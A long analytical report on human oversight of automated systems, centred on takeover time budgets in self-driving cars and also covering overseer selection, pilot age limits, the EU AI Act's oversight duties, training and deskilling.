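Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard rather than a number of seconds. After a self-driving car issues a "transition demand", the person in charge must have enough time to prepare to take control and then take it. The car must drive safely and legally in the meantime, and be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond.

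The Act also requires the demand to be perceptible to anyone who may legally be in charge of the car, including disabled people. A longer time limit doesn't help someone who never notices the signal. Deaf people may drive in Britain, so a spoken warning alone would not be enough, and someone who is reading could miss a light on the dashboard. The car will therefore probably need a vibrating seat or something similar.

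The length of the transition period has legal consequences for slow drivers. While the car is driving itself, the person in charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but this protection generally ends with the transition period. If the authorities accepted a period in which 95 per cent of people can take over, the other 5 per cent would become responsible for a car they did not yet control. Deciding what share of people must be able to take over in time is therefore partly a question of fairness, and engineers should not settle it alone.

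### Whether the slowest person should set the limit

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) write in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* that research has moved away from designing for everyone. There are good reasons to return to it. A limit that the slowest people can meet protects them without anyone having to identify them. The system doesn't need the driver's age, a medical record or a camera on the driver's face, and nobody has to admit to being slow. The limit also protects people who are normally quick but are tired or absorbed in a message, and the figures for fog suggest that the slowest person on a given day may not be the one the designer had in mind.

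A longer limit also suits many older people. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which older participants preferred a time budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. But the best limit for comfort may differ from the best limit for safety. Another study in their review tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found that 10 seconds was acceptable and that very long budgets improved safety little. Recommendations in the studies they tabulate varied from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because some researchers aimed to prevent crashes and others to keep people comfortable.

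The main objection is that a very early request can look like a false alarm. A driver who looks up and sees an empty road may decide that the car has made a mistake and go back to reading. Liang and colleagues consider this dangerous because the driver may then not respond at all. The same problem can occur with a moderate time budget if the car is moving slowly. In one experiment they describe, 7 seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

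The takeover times give a rough estimate of when this objection outweighs the benefit of a longer budget. Lengthening the budget from 10 to 14 seconds would reduce the share of older drivers who do not take over in time from about 1.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the earlier request led more than about 1.1 per cent of them to dismiss it, the longer budget would do more harm than good. None of the studies in the review gives a rate of dismissed requests to compare with this figure. A designer who wants a long budget should therefore measure how many people ignore the request, as well as how quickly the others respond.

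The system's predictions also become less certain the further ahead it has to make them. A car that has to predict 17 seconds in advance whether it can handle roadworks will make more unnecessary requests for help, and each one gives drivers another reason to ignore the next request.

If the system continues a harmful action until the time limit expires, a limit long enough for the slowest overseer also prolongs the harm. For example, some clerks need ten minutes to read an alert that an automated payment system has started sending money to a fraudster. The system should stop the payments at once, rather than continue them for those ten minutes, and give the clerk as long as necessary to decide whether to resume them.

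Some of these objections apply to a single long warning rather than to the extra time itself. A car could first calmly tell the driver why it will need them ("roadworks in 600 metres") and then follow with an urgent request. Slow drivers could put the tablet away after the first message, and the stated reason would make that message look less like a mistake. Similarly, Li and colleagues recommend that the car tell drivers about snow or fog before any takeover becomes necessary, and that it project the surroundings onto the windscreen during the takeover to make up for poor visibility.

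The time limit has to rise steeply to include the slowest few people. For the older drivers, raising coverage from 95 to 99 per cent adds 2.5 seconds, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds another 3.7. A sensible compromise is to set the limit at a high percentile of response times for everyone admitted as an overseer, and to make the fallback good enough for the rest. The limit could instead vary from person to person, but the system would then need some information about each one.

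### When no time limit is long enough

Some situations leave less time than even a fast person needs. Li and colleagues describe an experiment with time budgets of 1.5, 2.2 and 2.8 seconds, and collisions occurred with all three. Selecting or training drivers would not make such a handoff safe for the public. In other situations, like the fog, the person has plenty of time but can't see what to do with it. Some people will not respond to any request, because they are asleep or have fainted.

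The system must not depend on a person in any of these cases. The designer can automate the response, keep the system out of the situation, or change the situation to allow more time. If a plant cannot show that there is enough time for a manual action, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests fire barriers with detectors and automatic extinguishing systems. It also mentions using several people instead of one, which shortens the time required.

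A car can give its driver more time by slowing down. Suppose its sensors recognise an obstacle from 200 metres. At 100 km/h, the driver has 7.2 seconds, less than half the 17 seconds calculated above. To give the driver 17 seconds, the car would have to travel at 42 km/h or less. Or it could begin to brake gently when it makes the request. At 2 m/s² it would stop after 193 metres, just before the obstacle, even if the driver did nothing. A driver who responds within a few seconds can still change lanes and avoid the stop. If the driver needs 14 seconds, the car will already have stopped. That is inconvenient, and may be dangerous if other traffic is close behind, but it is much better than a collision.

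This reverses the usual order of design. Instead of asking how long people need and hoping that the fallback rarely matters, the designer first makes sure that the fallback works and then gives people as much time as it leaves. The latest moment at which the fallback can begin is

latest start = time budget − (stopping distance ÷ speed)

At 100 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² takes 96 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 3.5 seconds at full speed. With the 17-second budget, it must therefore begin to brake no later than 13.5 seconds after the request. That is the driver's actual time limit, so the designer should compare the slowest takeover times with 13.5 seconds rather than 17.

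Automatic safety controls also fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared them with trained operators in 1982. According to its *Item B-17*, the comparison assumed that operators would fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early phase of an emergency and once in 1,000 later on, and that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. These were rough planning figures, and the commission stressed that its analysis was very uncertain. It closed the question in 2000 without requiring more automation, concluding that better training, simulators and emergency procedures, together with safety reviews of every plant, had addressed the concern.

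A person and a fallback together can be much more reliable than either alone, provided they fail for different reasons. If the person is too late once in 100 times and the fallback fails in one in 100 of those cases, both fail only once in 10,000 times. But fog that hides an obstacle from the driver may also hide it from the car's cameras, and a power failure may both silence the alarm and disable the brakes. A fallback should therefore rely as little as possible on the parts whose failure caused the request.

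The automatic fallback should also leave the system in a state that stays safe until someone intervenes, however long that takes. A car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on is safer than one stopped in a fast lane, and the car should call for help if the driver still does not respond. The designer also has to decide what happens if a slow driver grabs the wheel halfway through the stop. Returning control at once could hand a braking car to someone who has only just looked up, while refusing could stop an alert driver from avoiding a lorry behind. One option is to let the driver steer immediately but keep braking until they press a pedal firmly.

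The fallback is often easier for software, because many tasks can wait. If an AI agent pauses before sending a payment, its overseer needs no time limit unless the delay causes harm. A person who takes twenty minutes to check the payment can oversee it as safely as one who takes two.

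## Adjusting the handoff to the person and the moment

A time limit that suits the slowest driver is much longer than most drivers need. An adaptive handoff is meant to avoid this by adjusting to the overseer's measured ability or present state. Researchers have mostly studied the timing of takeover requests in cars.

### From sensing to warning

Suppose a car's map shows that it will reach roadworks in 20 seconds. An adaptive system then goes through five steps:

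1. Sense what the driver is doing and how busy the road is.
2. Predict the takeover time.
3. Add a takeover buffer, which now also has to absorb any error in the prediction.
4. Compare the total with the time available.
5. Wait, warn the driver, make the task easier or start the safe fallback.

If the car notices roadworks 20 seconds ahead and the driver is watching the road, the system might predict a takeover time of 2 seconds and add a buffer of 5.5 seconds. It can then wait 12.5 seconds before asking the driver to take over. If the driver picks up a phone and the predicted time rises to 4 seconds, the system has to ask 2 seconds sooner. If the car had noticed the roadworks only 9 seconds ahead, the driver with the phone would be half a second short, and the car could slow down to make up the difference. If the driver is unconscious, the car should begin its fallback at once.

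Liang and colleagues trace the comparison in the fourth step to Marberger and colleagues (2017), who used it to measure how available a driver is:

driver availability = time available − time required for a safe takeover

If the driver has 12 seconds to take over and needs 9, availability is 3 seconds. If the driver has only 7 seconds, availability is −2 seconds, and the car should not rely on the driver. A result of 3 seconds is reassuring only if the system's estimate of the required time is accurate to within a second or two.

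A system that senses what the driver is doing can roughly estimate how long they need to take over. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with no other task had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.9 to 2.6 seconds for drivers doing another task, such as reading news or watching videos. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) describes a neural network that continuously updates an index of readiness, using the last two seconds of data on the driver's gaze, posture, hands and feet. The short window lets the index fall quickly when someone picks up a phone, but a driver who has looked up for two seconds may not yet understand the traffic.

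Every sensor has weaknesses. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues notes that cameras can fail in poor light or when the face is covered, movement disturbs wearable heart-rate sensors, and questionnaires can't track moment-to-moment changes. The review is inconsistent about cameras. Its text describes measures of visual attention as ready for use, but its table of sensors lists the evidence for them as still emerging.

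### How large the buffer should be

The simulator study by Liang and colleagues is the most direct evidence on the size of the buffer. Each of the 57 drivers took over nine times, once for every combination of three traffic densities and three levels of the memory task, always with the same 7 seconds. After each takeover they rated their satisfaction and the risk, and said how much more or less time they would have liked. Takeovers went best with buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds, when drivers were most satisfied, felt almost no risk and braked more gently. Nobody crashed at any buffer length.

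But the budget was always 7 seconds, so only drivers who took over within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. Whatever made those takeovers fast may also have made them smooth. The experiment therefore can't show that a driver who needs 5 seconds to take over would do equally well if the car allowed 10.5.

Drivers who took over in 1 to 2 seconds wanted a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, and those who took 3 to 7 seconds wanted 5.30. Liang and colleagues turned this into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The average error between the resulting budgets and the ones drivers said they wanted was 13 per cent smaller than with a fixed 7 seconds. This is a weak test, because drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds. A fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have matched their wishes just as well.

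Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers never experienced an adjusted budget. Every takeover also ended in the same lane change, so the experiment can't show whether a harder manoeuvre needs a larger buffer. The researchers intend the method only for situations the car can predict, because a sudden cut-in leaves no time to adjust.

The piecewise rule can also give less time to a driver who is predicted to need more. A predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gives a budget of 9.35 seconds, while 3.1 seconds gives only 8.40. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, puts the rule's switch point at 3 seconds in one chapter and at 2 seconds in the conclusion. For a prediction of 2.5 seconds, the two versions' budgets differ by about a second.

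The review instead suggests that slow drivers usually need a larger buffer, because whatever delays them, such as heavy traffic, also makes the manoeuvre harder. In the simulator, however, the time drivers needed for the manoeuvre had no clear relation to their takeover time. Until someone settles this, using the same buffer for everyone is safer than giving slow drivers a smaller one.

*Triboelectric sensor gloves for real-time behavior identification and takeover time adjustment* (Lu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts the time budget to the driver's activity. Its gloves sense hand movements and distinguish six activities with 94.72 per cent accuracy, and the system applies the minimum time budget for the activity it identifies. Lu and colleagues report safer and steadier takeovers with the adjustment than without it. Extra time alone can improve takeovers, so a designer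 would have to compare the system with a fixed budget of the same average length to tell whether the adjustment itself helps. The gloves also misidentify about one activity in 19, and drivers would have to be willing to wear them.

### How well a system can predict takeover time

The second step is the weakest. Liang tried to predict the times of 479 individual takeovers in the simulator from 13 driver characteristics, including age, gender, distance driven, trust in automation and attitude to risk. Together these explained about 1 per cent of the variation in takeover time. Spare capacity, meaning how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the takeover, explained about 13 per cent. A model using all the variables explained 14 per cent. Its typical error was 1.21 seconds, only slightly better than the error of about 1.31 seconds from guessing the average for everyone.

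Even this model could not have been used in a car, because it relied on drivers' reports of their spare capacity, which they gave after each takeover. Liang proposes estimating spare capacity before the takeover from the driver's gaze and activity, but this would add errors.

When Liang grouped takeovers by spare capacity, a straight line explained 96 per cent of the variation between the groups' averages. But an adaptive system has to predict a single takeover, so the 13 per cent figure is the relevant one.

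Some models do better, probably because they use more varied situations. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), a model by Gold and colleagues explained 43 per cent of the variation in 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments, with a typical error of 0.81 seconds. The model used the time budget, traffic density, number of previous takeovers, lane and the driver's age. A car can measure the first four without any information about the driver's abilities.

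Weak predictions are worst for the slowest takeovers, which matter most. If a well-calibrated model explains a share R² of the variation, then among takeovers that actually last t seconds

average prediction = overall mean + R² × (t − overall mean)

If the relation is roughly linear, the overall mean is 3 seconds and R² is 0.14, the model predicts an average of only 3.7 seconds for takeovers that actually take 8. With an R² of 0.43, it would predict 5.2 seconds. The training data contain few slow takeovers and little that distinguishes them beforehand, so the model predicts a time close to normal.

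A high accuracy figure can hide this problem. *DeepTake* (2020) combines several sensors to predict whether, when and how well a driver will take over. Liang reports that it sorted takeover times into under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds and over 7 seconds with 93 per cent accuracy, while an earlier model with four categories reached 61 per cent. But if 5 per cent of takeovers last more than 7 seconds, a system could misclassify all of them and still be 95 per cent accurate. The designer should therefore check the slowest tenth of takeovers separately. If nearly all the predictions there are too short, the system does not work for the slow drivers it was meant to help.

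*Drivers' visual-distracted take-over performance model* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2021) uses regression to relate the time left when the driver took over to the time budget and the share of time the driver's face had pointed towards the distraction, rather than predicting takeover time directly. A system can set a minimum for the time left, measure where the driver has been facing, and use the equation to calculate how early to make the request.

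Their equation explained about 75 per cent of the variation in the time left, but much of this may come from how the time left is calculated. It is the budget minus the takeover time, so it increases with the budget even if nobody can predict the takeover time. Suppose budgets have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and takeover times are unrelated to them and have a standard deviation of 1 second. The budget alone then explains 2² ÷ (2² + 1²), or 80 per cent, of the variation in the time left.

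Supporters of adaptation can reply that a system could learn from each driver's takeovers, as Liang recommends. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) notes that most current models do not update themselves in use. Learning would help with drivers who are consistently slow, though one who takes over once a month provides little data. Learning would help less with a driver who is usually quick but has slept badly.

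### Allowing for wrong predictions

Suppose a system predicts a takeover time of 3 seconds and adds a buffer of 5.5 seconds, so the driver has 8.5 seconds in total. If the manoeuvre takes 3 seconds, the driver has to take over within 5.5 seconds. The scheme fails if the prediction is more than 2.5 seconds too short. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, slightly worse than in Liang's model, this happens in about 5 per cent of takeovers.

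The system can reduce this by using an upper percentile of the prediction instead of its average. The 95th percentile is 3 + 1.645 × 1.5, or about 5.5 seconds, so the budget becomes 11 seconds. The system can also give everyone a minimum budget, such as 10 seconds. The table also includes a slow driver who takes 5 seconds on average, with the same spread, but for whom the system predicts 3.5 seconds.

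| Rule | Typical driver: budget | Typical driver: failures | Slow driver: budget | Slow driver: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction + 5.5 s | 8.5 s | 4.8% | 9.0 s | 25% |
| The same, but at least 10 s | 10 s | 0.4% | 10 s | 9% |
| 95th percentile of prediction + 5.5 s | 11 s | 0.05% | 11.5 s | 1% |

These figures are optimistic because takeover times are right-skewed. Under a log-normal distribution with the same average and spread, the typical driver's failure rate under the last rule would be about 1 per cent rather than 0.05 per cent.

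Adaptation can shorten time budgets as well as lengthen them, so a minimum budget protects people whom the system wrongly takes to be quick. For example, Tanshi and Söffker (2024) studied variable budgets of 4, 5 and 6 seconds alongside a fixed budget of 7 seconds in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*.

But with a generous minimum, the time budget would rarely adapt. With a minimum of 10 seconds and a buffer of 5.5, the prediction changes the budget only when it exceeds 4.5 seconds. If takeovers average 3 seconds and the model is as weak as Liang's, only about one prediction in 1,000 would be that high. The system would almost always give drivers the same 10 seconds, despite the added expense of a camera. Adaptation becomes worthwhile when the system can recognise large differences, such as between a driver who is watching the road and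 one who is asleep.

### Warning in two stages

A system can avoid some of this guesswork by sending a calm advance message before the urgent request. According to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers in earlier experiments reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice, took over most safely and with the least effort with 7, and were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30. These comparisons between experiments are rough, but they suggest that a single warning can't achieve all three.

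Liang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which drivers preferred a gap of 7 seconds between the two messages, which gave them enough time to understand the situation and take over well. With a 9-second gap, they turned more of their attention back to their other task. A driver who reads slowly or has to put down a laptop may need longer, so the system could extend the gap until it detects that the driver has put the task aside. If it detects nothing, it should still send the second message on time.

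A sleeping driver needs more than a gentle reminder. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator in which the car raised the reclined seat and warned the driver that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every 5 seconds and became continuous for the last 5 seconds, after which the car came to a standstill. This escalation does not require predicting how quickly a particular person wakes up.

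Both the timing and the warning signal can adapt to the driver. *Driver Monitoring Systems* (Mersinger, Graff and colleagues, 2023) cites design advice that warning sounds should be about 70 decibels for younger adults and 85 to 90 for older ones. It also describes General Motors' Super Cruise, which starts with a flashing light on the steering wheel, then adds beeps or a vibrating seat, and then a voice. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows down and contacts an adviser. Much of this can be done without predicting what a driver needs. For example, a driver who is hard of hearing could choose a louder sound or a vibrating seat in the settings, as long as the car never lets anyone turn the warning off.

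### When cameras work better for some people

Camera readings may be wrong more often for some drivers than for others. Mersinger and colleagues list sunglasses, ordinary glasses and bright sunlight among the things that make eyes hard to track. People who wear bifocals may hold their heads at an unusual angle. Others have a squint, sight in only one eye or a stiff neck, and some of these conditions become more common with age. The method of Li, Hou and colleagues uses only the direction of the face, so it could easily give the wrong result for a driver with a stiff neck. Someone who reads a tablet by moving only their eyes would appear to be watching the road and would get too short a budget.

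Skin colour and ethnicity may also affect how well driver cameras work. Mersinger and colleagues cite studies in which the accuracy of face recognition varied with ethnicity and pedestrian-detection software performed worse on people with darker skin. Tracking a driver's gaze is a different task, so these studies give reason to test driver cameras but don't prove that the cameras work unequally. The researchers also found in 2023 that little work had examined how such systems perform with older drivers. Liang's thesis says researchers still need to test adaptive budgets with older drivers and people with cognitive impairments, among others.

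Average accuracy won't show that a camera works much worse for some drivers. If it judges attention correctly 97 per cent of the time for nine tenths of drivers and 77 per cent of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. The designer should compare groups by error rate and by how often the camera fails to find the eyes at all. A few minutes of ordinary driving per person may be enough to expose a serious difference in the second measure.

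Supporters of adaptation would combine the camera with sensors in the wheel, pedals and seat, so that the system does not depend on a clear view of the driver's eyes. If the sensors disagree or the camera loses track of the face, the system can treat the driver's state as unknown and allow the longest time to take over. This is safe, but drivers whose faces the camera tracks poorly will get more early requests than other drivers, and may learn to ignore them.

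### How drivers respond to a changing system

Drivers can learn roughly how long they have after a warning if the time budget is fixed, but if it adapts, the same sound may mean 8 seconds one day and 12 the next. To test whether this confuses drivers, a designer can give one group fixed timing and another adaptive timing across a dozen takeovers. If only the fixed-timing group becomes quicker and steadier, the changing behaviour is making the system hard to learn. The designer can also ask drivers after each takeover how much time they thought they had.

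The argument for adaptation is that drivers care more about the buffer, the time left after they take control, and a good adaptive system keeps it constant. Drivers in the simulator did want fairly similar buffers whatever their takeover time. But a system can keep the buffer constant only if it predicts takeover times accurately. With Liang's best model, the buffer would vary by about 1.2 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for a fixed time budget, so drivers would hardly notice the benefit. An on-screen countdown might help more, because drivers would not have to guess how much time they have.

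Drivers may also come to rely on an early warning. Once they trust it, they may get more absorbed in a film, sit further back or stop glancing at the road. Their takeovers would still look fine as long as the early warning works. The designer can check for this problem safely in a simulator by testing whether takeovers without the early warning get slower over several months of use. An earlier but less certain sign is that drivers spend a growing share of their time facing away from the road.

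At level 3 the driver is allowed to stop watching, so the system is partly meant to let drivers rely on the warning. This reliance may also be worth the risk. Suppose 5 per cent of takeovers fail without early warnings. When an early warning is given, only 1 per cent fail, but the warning is missing in one takeover in 20, and drivers who have come to rely on it then fail 20 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is still only about 2 per cent. Relying on the warning is much more dangerous at level 2, where the driver has to notice faults that the system misses.

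The stress of a takeover could also affect how drivers respond to the next one. *Coordination of Takeover Maneuvers in Highly Automated Driving Considering Driver Availability* describes a technical coordinator that resolves conflicts between driver and automation by considering the state of both. In its driving experiment, people reacted only slightly more slowly after doing other tasks, but their stress rose clearly after takeovers. A system that measures only takeover time would not detect this rise in stress.

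### Keeping ability data private

To adapt to a person, a system has to collect information that they may not want others to have. A record of slow takeovers could interest an insurer, an employer or a licensing authority. Lin, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving*, found that drivers at high risk of crashing braked later after a takeover request than those at lower risk, so a carmaker might also want drivers' accident histories. People may respond by covering the camera, borrowing someone else's profile or switching the feature off. If drivers who are slow to take over do this more often than others, the adaptation will miss many of the people it was designed to help.

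Advocates of adaptation can point out that the most sensitive data are often the least useful. The 13 personal characteristics in Liang's model barely improved its predictions, so a car has little reason to store them. It can instead detect whether a driver is holding a phone, time the request accordingly and delete the images within seconds. Liang calls for monitoring that protects privacy in this way without disturbing the driver.

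The car should not delete everything, because crash investigators need to know how much time it gave the driver and why. In their review, Liang and colleagues expect legal disputes to depend heavily on such recordings. A reasonable compromise is to keep, for each request, the predicted takeover time, the budget and the driver's response, but not the video or a lasting score of the driver's ability. Drivers should be able to see this record, and those who refuse a personal profile should still get the full minimum budget.

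## Selecting, training and pairing overseers

An airline, a hospital or a power company can choose its overseers, train them for months and put two of them on the same shift, whereas an adaptive car has to work with whoever is driving.

Whether a designer can select overseers depends on who controls admission to the job. An employer can test applicants, retest them every year and move people who struggle to other work. A carmaker has to accept everyone with a driving licence, and the licence test covers driving rather than supervising automation. Consumer software has no admission test, so anyone who can install an AI agent can oversee one. A company could unlock a risky feature only after a practice session, but people share accounts and forget what they practised. When designers can't select overseers, safety has to depend mostly on the time limit and the safe fallback. Even for employers,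 strict selection helps only if enough people pass.

### Age limits and tests of the task

Airlines use both an age limit and regular tests. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets the age limit for international commercial pilots at 60 when they fly alone and 65 when they fly in a crew, according to Airways. Countries may let older pilots fly in their own airspace. The first international limit, in 1919, was 45, according to a working paper at ICAO (2022), and the present limit of 65 has applied to both pilots in a crew since November 2006.

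In 2025 the airlines' trade association, IATA, proposed raising the age limit for crews to 67. According to FlightGlobal, it cited better health among pilots and a worldwide pilot shortage. ICAO's Assembly left the limit at 65. According to Jordaan's *Outcomes of the 42nd ICAO Assembly (AVMED)*, the responsible commission considered the medical science inconclusive and asked countries for more data. The pilots' union ALPA welcomed the decision in *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025), saying that the science and data do not support an increase. IATA emphasised the broad support for collecting data on whether an increase is feasible.

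Data on older pilots are thin partly because age limits leave few countries able to observe how pilots perform at 66. ICAO (2025) surveyed its 193 member states about older pilots, and 70 replied. Of the 65 states that gave their limit for international crews, 59 set it at age 65 and four allowed older pilots. Authorities also stop receiving data on pilots' health once they retire. ICAO concluded that the data were too limited for an evidence-informed decision. Some states commented that impaired thinking and slower reactions were a bigger risk than physical disease, and that training or simulator checks could reveal medical problems.

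Canada and five other countries, together with IATA, had already argued for judging pilots individually in ICAO's *Levering Technology and Oversight Activities to Assess Pilot Age Limit* (2024). They call age an easy stand-in for fitness and note that regular simulator tests already include complex emergencies. Mental illness and substance misuse, which they consider among the most serious health risks in aviation today, are more common in younger pilots, so an age limit may give the false impression that young pilots are safe. They also say that experience on domestic flights shows no harm to safety from higher limits, but ICAO's later survey could not establish this.

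It is hard to tell from accident records whether older pilots' health makes flying less safe. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Ted Cruz quoted a US government report that attributed no accidents or incidents to the health of pilots aged 60 or over. But if an event has not occurred in n flights, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). After a million flights without such an accident, the true rate could still be three per million, which would be far too high for an airline.

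An age limit and a simulator test also protect against different risks. The test measures whether a pilot can handle an engine fire today, but it can't predict whether they will have a stroke next month. Age predicts strokes, though weakly for any one person. The strongest reason for an age limit is therefore the risk of sudden incapacity, which a second pilot also protects against. A test of the task is a more direct way to detect slow reactions or poor judgement.

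Researchers in Zurich developed one such test for airport security, the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, in which applicants look at X-ray images of bags and decide whether each contains a gun or a knife. Some weapons appear at unusual angles or behind other objects, and some bags are very cluttered. Because everyone knows roughly what guns and knives look like, the test mainly measures how well applicants recognise them in difficult images, rather than knowledge they could gain from training. The employer can later check the test's value by comparing the scores of the people it hired with how many planted images they detect at work. The test can't measure everything the job needs, such as staying attentive through a quiet shift.

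### What age-discrimination law allows

EU and United States law both require employers to justify age limits at work. The EU's Employment Equality Directive (2000) allows different treatment by age if the job genuinely requires it and the rule is proportionate. Lufthansa's collective agreement used to end pilots' contracts at 60. In *Prigge* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice found this disproportionate, because national and international rules let pilots fly until 65. In *Fries* (2017), the same court upheld the limit of 65 for commercial flights and did not require lawmakers to replace it with individual examinations.

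The leading US case, *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), concerned flight engineers, whose job was largely oversight. They sat at a side panel and monitored the aircraft's instruments, and did not normally touch the flight controls. Western Air Lines made them retire at 60. The Supreme Court held that an employer can defend such a rule by showing either that all or nearly all people over the age limit would be unable to do the job safely, or that judging them one by one would be impossible or highly impractical. The second becomes harder to show as tests of individual ability improve.

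Replacing the age limit with a test still leaves some legal risk. If older applicants fail a test more often, the employer may have to show that the test measures something the job requires. The Complacency Potential Rating Scale, on which older people score higher, would be hard to defend.

### Mistakes an imperfect test makes

Employers who select people with an imperfect test make two kinds of mistake: rejecting someone who could have done the job (a false exclusion) and accepting someone who can't (a false admission). Suppose 1,000 people apply to oversee a control room and 200 of them would perform too poorly. The employer doesn't know which 200, so it rejects the applicants with the lowest test scores.

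The table assumes that test scores and job performance both follow bell curves. A correlation of 0.5 would be good for a selection test, while 0.22 is about as strong as the link between age group and takeover time in the bad-weather driving experiment.

| Selection rule | Unsuitable people rejected | False exclusions | False admissions | Unsuitable share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
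| No selection | 0 | 0 | 200 | 20% |
| Reject the lowest 200 on a predictor with correlation 0.22 | 59 | 141 | 141 | 18% |
| Reject the lowest 200 on a test with correlation 0.5 | 87 | 113 | 113 | 14% |
| Reject the lowest 400 on a test with correlation 0.5 | 138 | 262 | 62 | 10% |

Rejecting 200 people at random would exclude 40 of the unsuitable ones. The weak predictor excludes only 19 more than that, and the better test excludes 47 more, but most of the people the better test rejects could have done the job. Raising the pass mark so that 400 people fail excludes another 51 unsuitable people and another 149 suitable ones.

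Where to set the pass mark depends on how bad each mistake is. If a false admission is k times as harmful as a false exclusion, the employer should reject an applicant whose chance of being unsuitable is greater than

1 ÷ (1 + k)

With k = 9, this means rejecting anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of being unsuitable, and the threshold rises to 50 per cent when k = 1. A good fallback reduces the damage a weak overseer can do, which lowers k and lets the employer admit more people.

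An employer can reduce both kinds of mistake by collecting more evidence about borderline applicants, for example with a second test or a supervised trial period. It should also expect the test to look less predictive than it is, because the lowest scorers were never hired and the correlation between test scores and job performance is lower among those who were.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider that supplies a high-risk AI system and the deployer that uses it. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

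The provider's duties are in Article 14. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
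- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop it in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act's definition of deployers excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so nobody has to select or train private users in this way.

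Neither article sets a pass mark, a number of training hours or the share of overseers who must succeed. A deployer could take "competence" to mean holding a job title or detecting faults at a measured rate, but only the measured rate would show whether oversight works. The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because a written warning may meet the literal requirement but change behaviour less than practice with the system's failures would.

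Gaube and colleagues include the overseer's willingness to intervene, which Article 26 does not mention. A well-trained clerk with full authority may still approve doubtful cases if the employer rewards speed. The "support" that Article 26 requires could cover this if deployers take it to include enough time, and protection from blame for stopping the system.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

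Official guidance is incomplete. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk on 19 May 2026 and planned others on how to comply. Slaughter and May, a law firm, noted that the drafts had no formal timetable for adoption, though the plan was to agree them before the rules take effect. Technical standards are late too. According to the European Parliament, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Deployers can use the extra time to measure how well their overseers detect faults.

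### Whether training narrows the differences

Training can widen the differences between people before it narrows them. Suppose two new overseers both miss 40 per cent of faults. Each hour of practice removes a fifth of one person's remaining misses and a tenth of the other's. After 5 hours they miss 13 and 24 per cent, a gap of 11 percentage points. After 20 hours they miss 0.5 and 5 per cent, a gap of about 4 points. The slower learner needs about 11 hours to reach the level the faster one reached in 5.

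Training everyone to the same standard, rather than for a fixed time, narrows the differences between overseers. *Does Job-Related Training Performance Decline With Age?* (Kubeck et al., 1996) pooled studies of job-related training and found that older adults on average mastered less of the material and took longer to finish. This supports giving people as much time as they need, though the average is a poor guide to how any one older person will do. Not everyone can reach every standard. If someone's detection rate stops improving well below the required level, more training won't help, and the designer should change the display or the task.

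### How fast skills fade

Overseers can lose a skill when they rely on a machine to do the task. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The doctors were experienced, so a drop of this size within months is worrying. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods.

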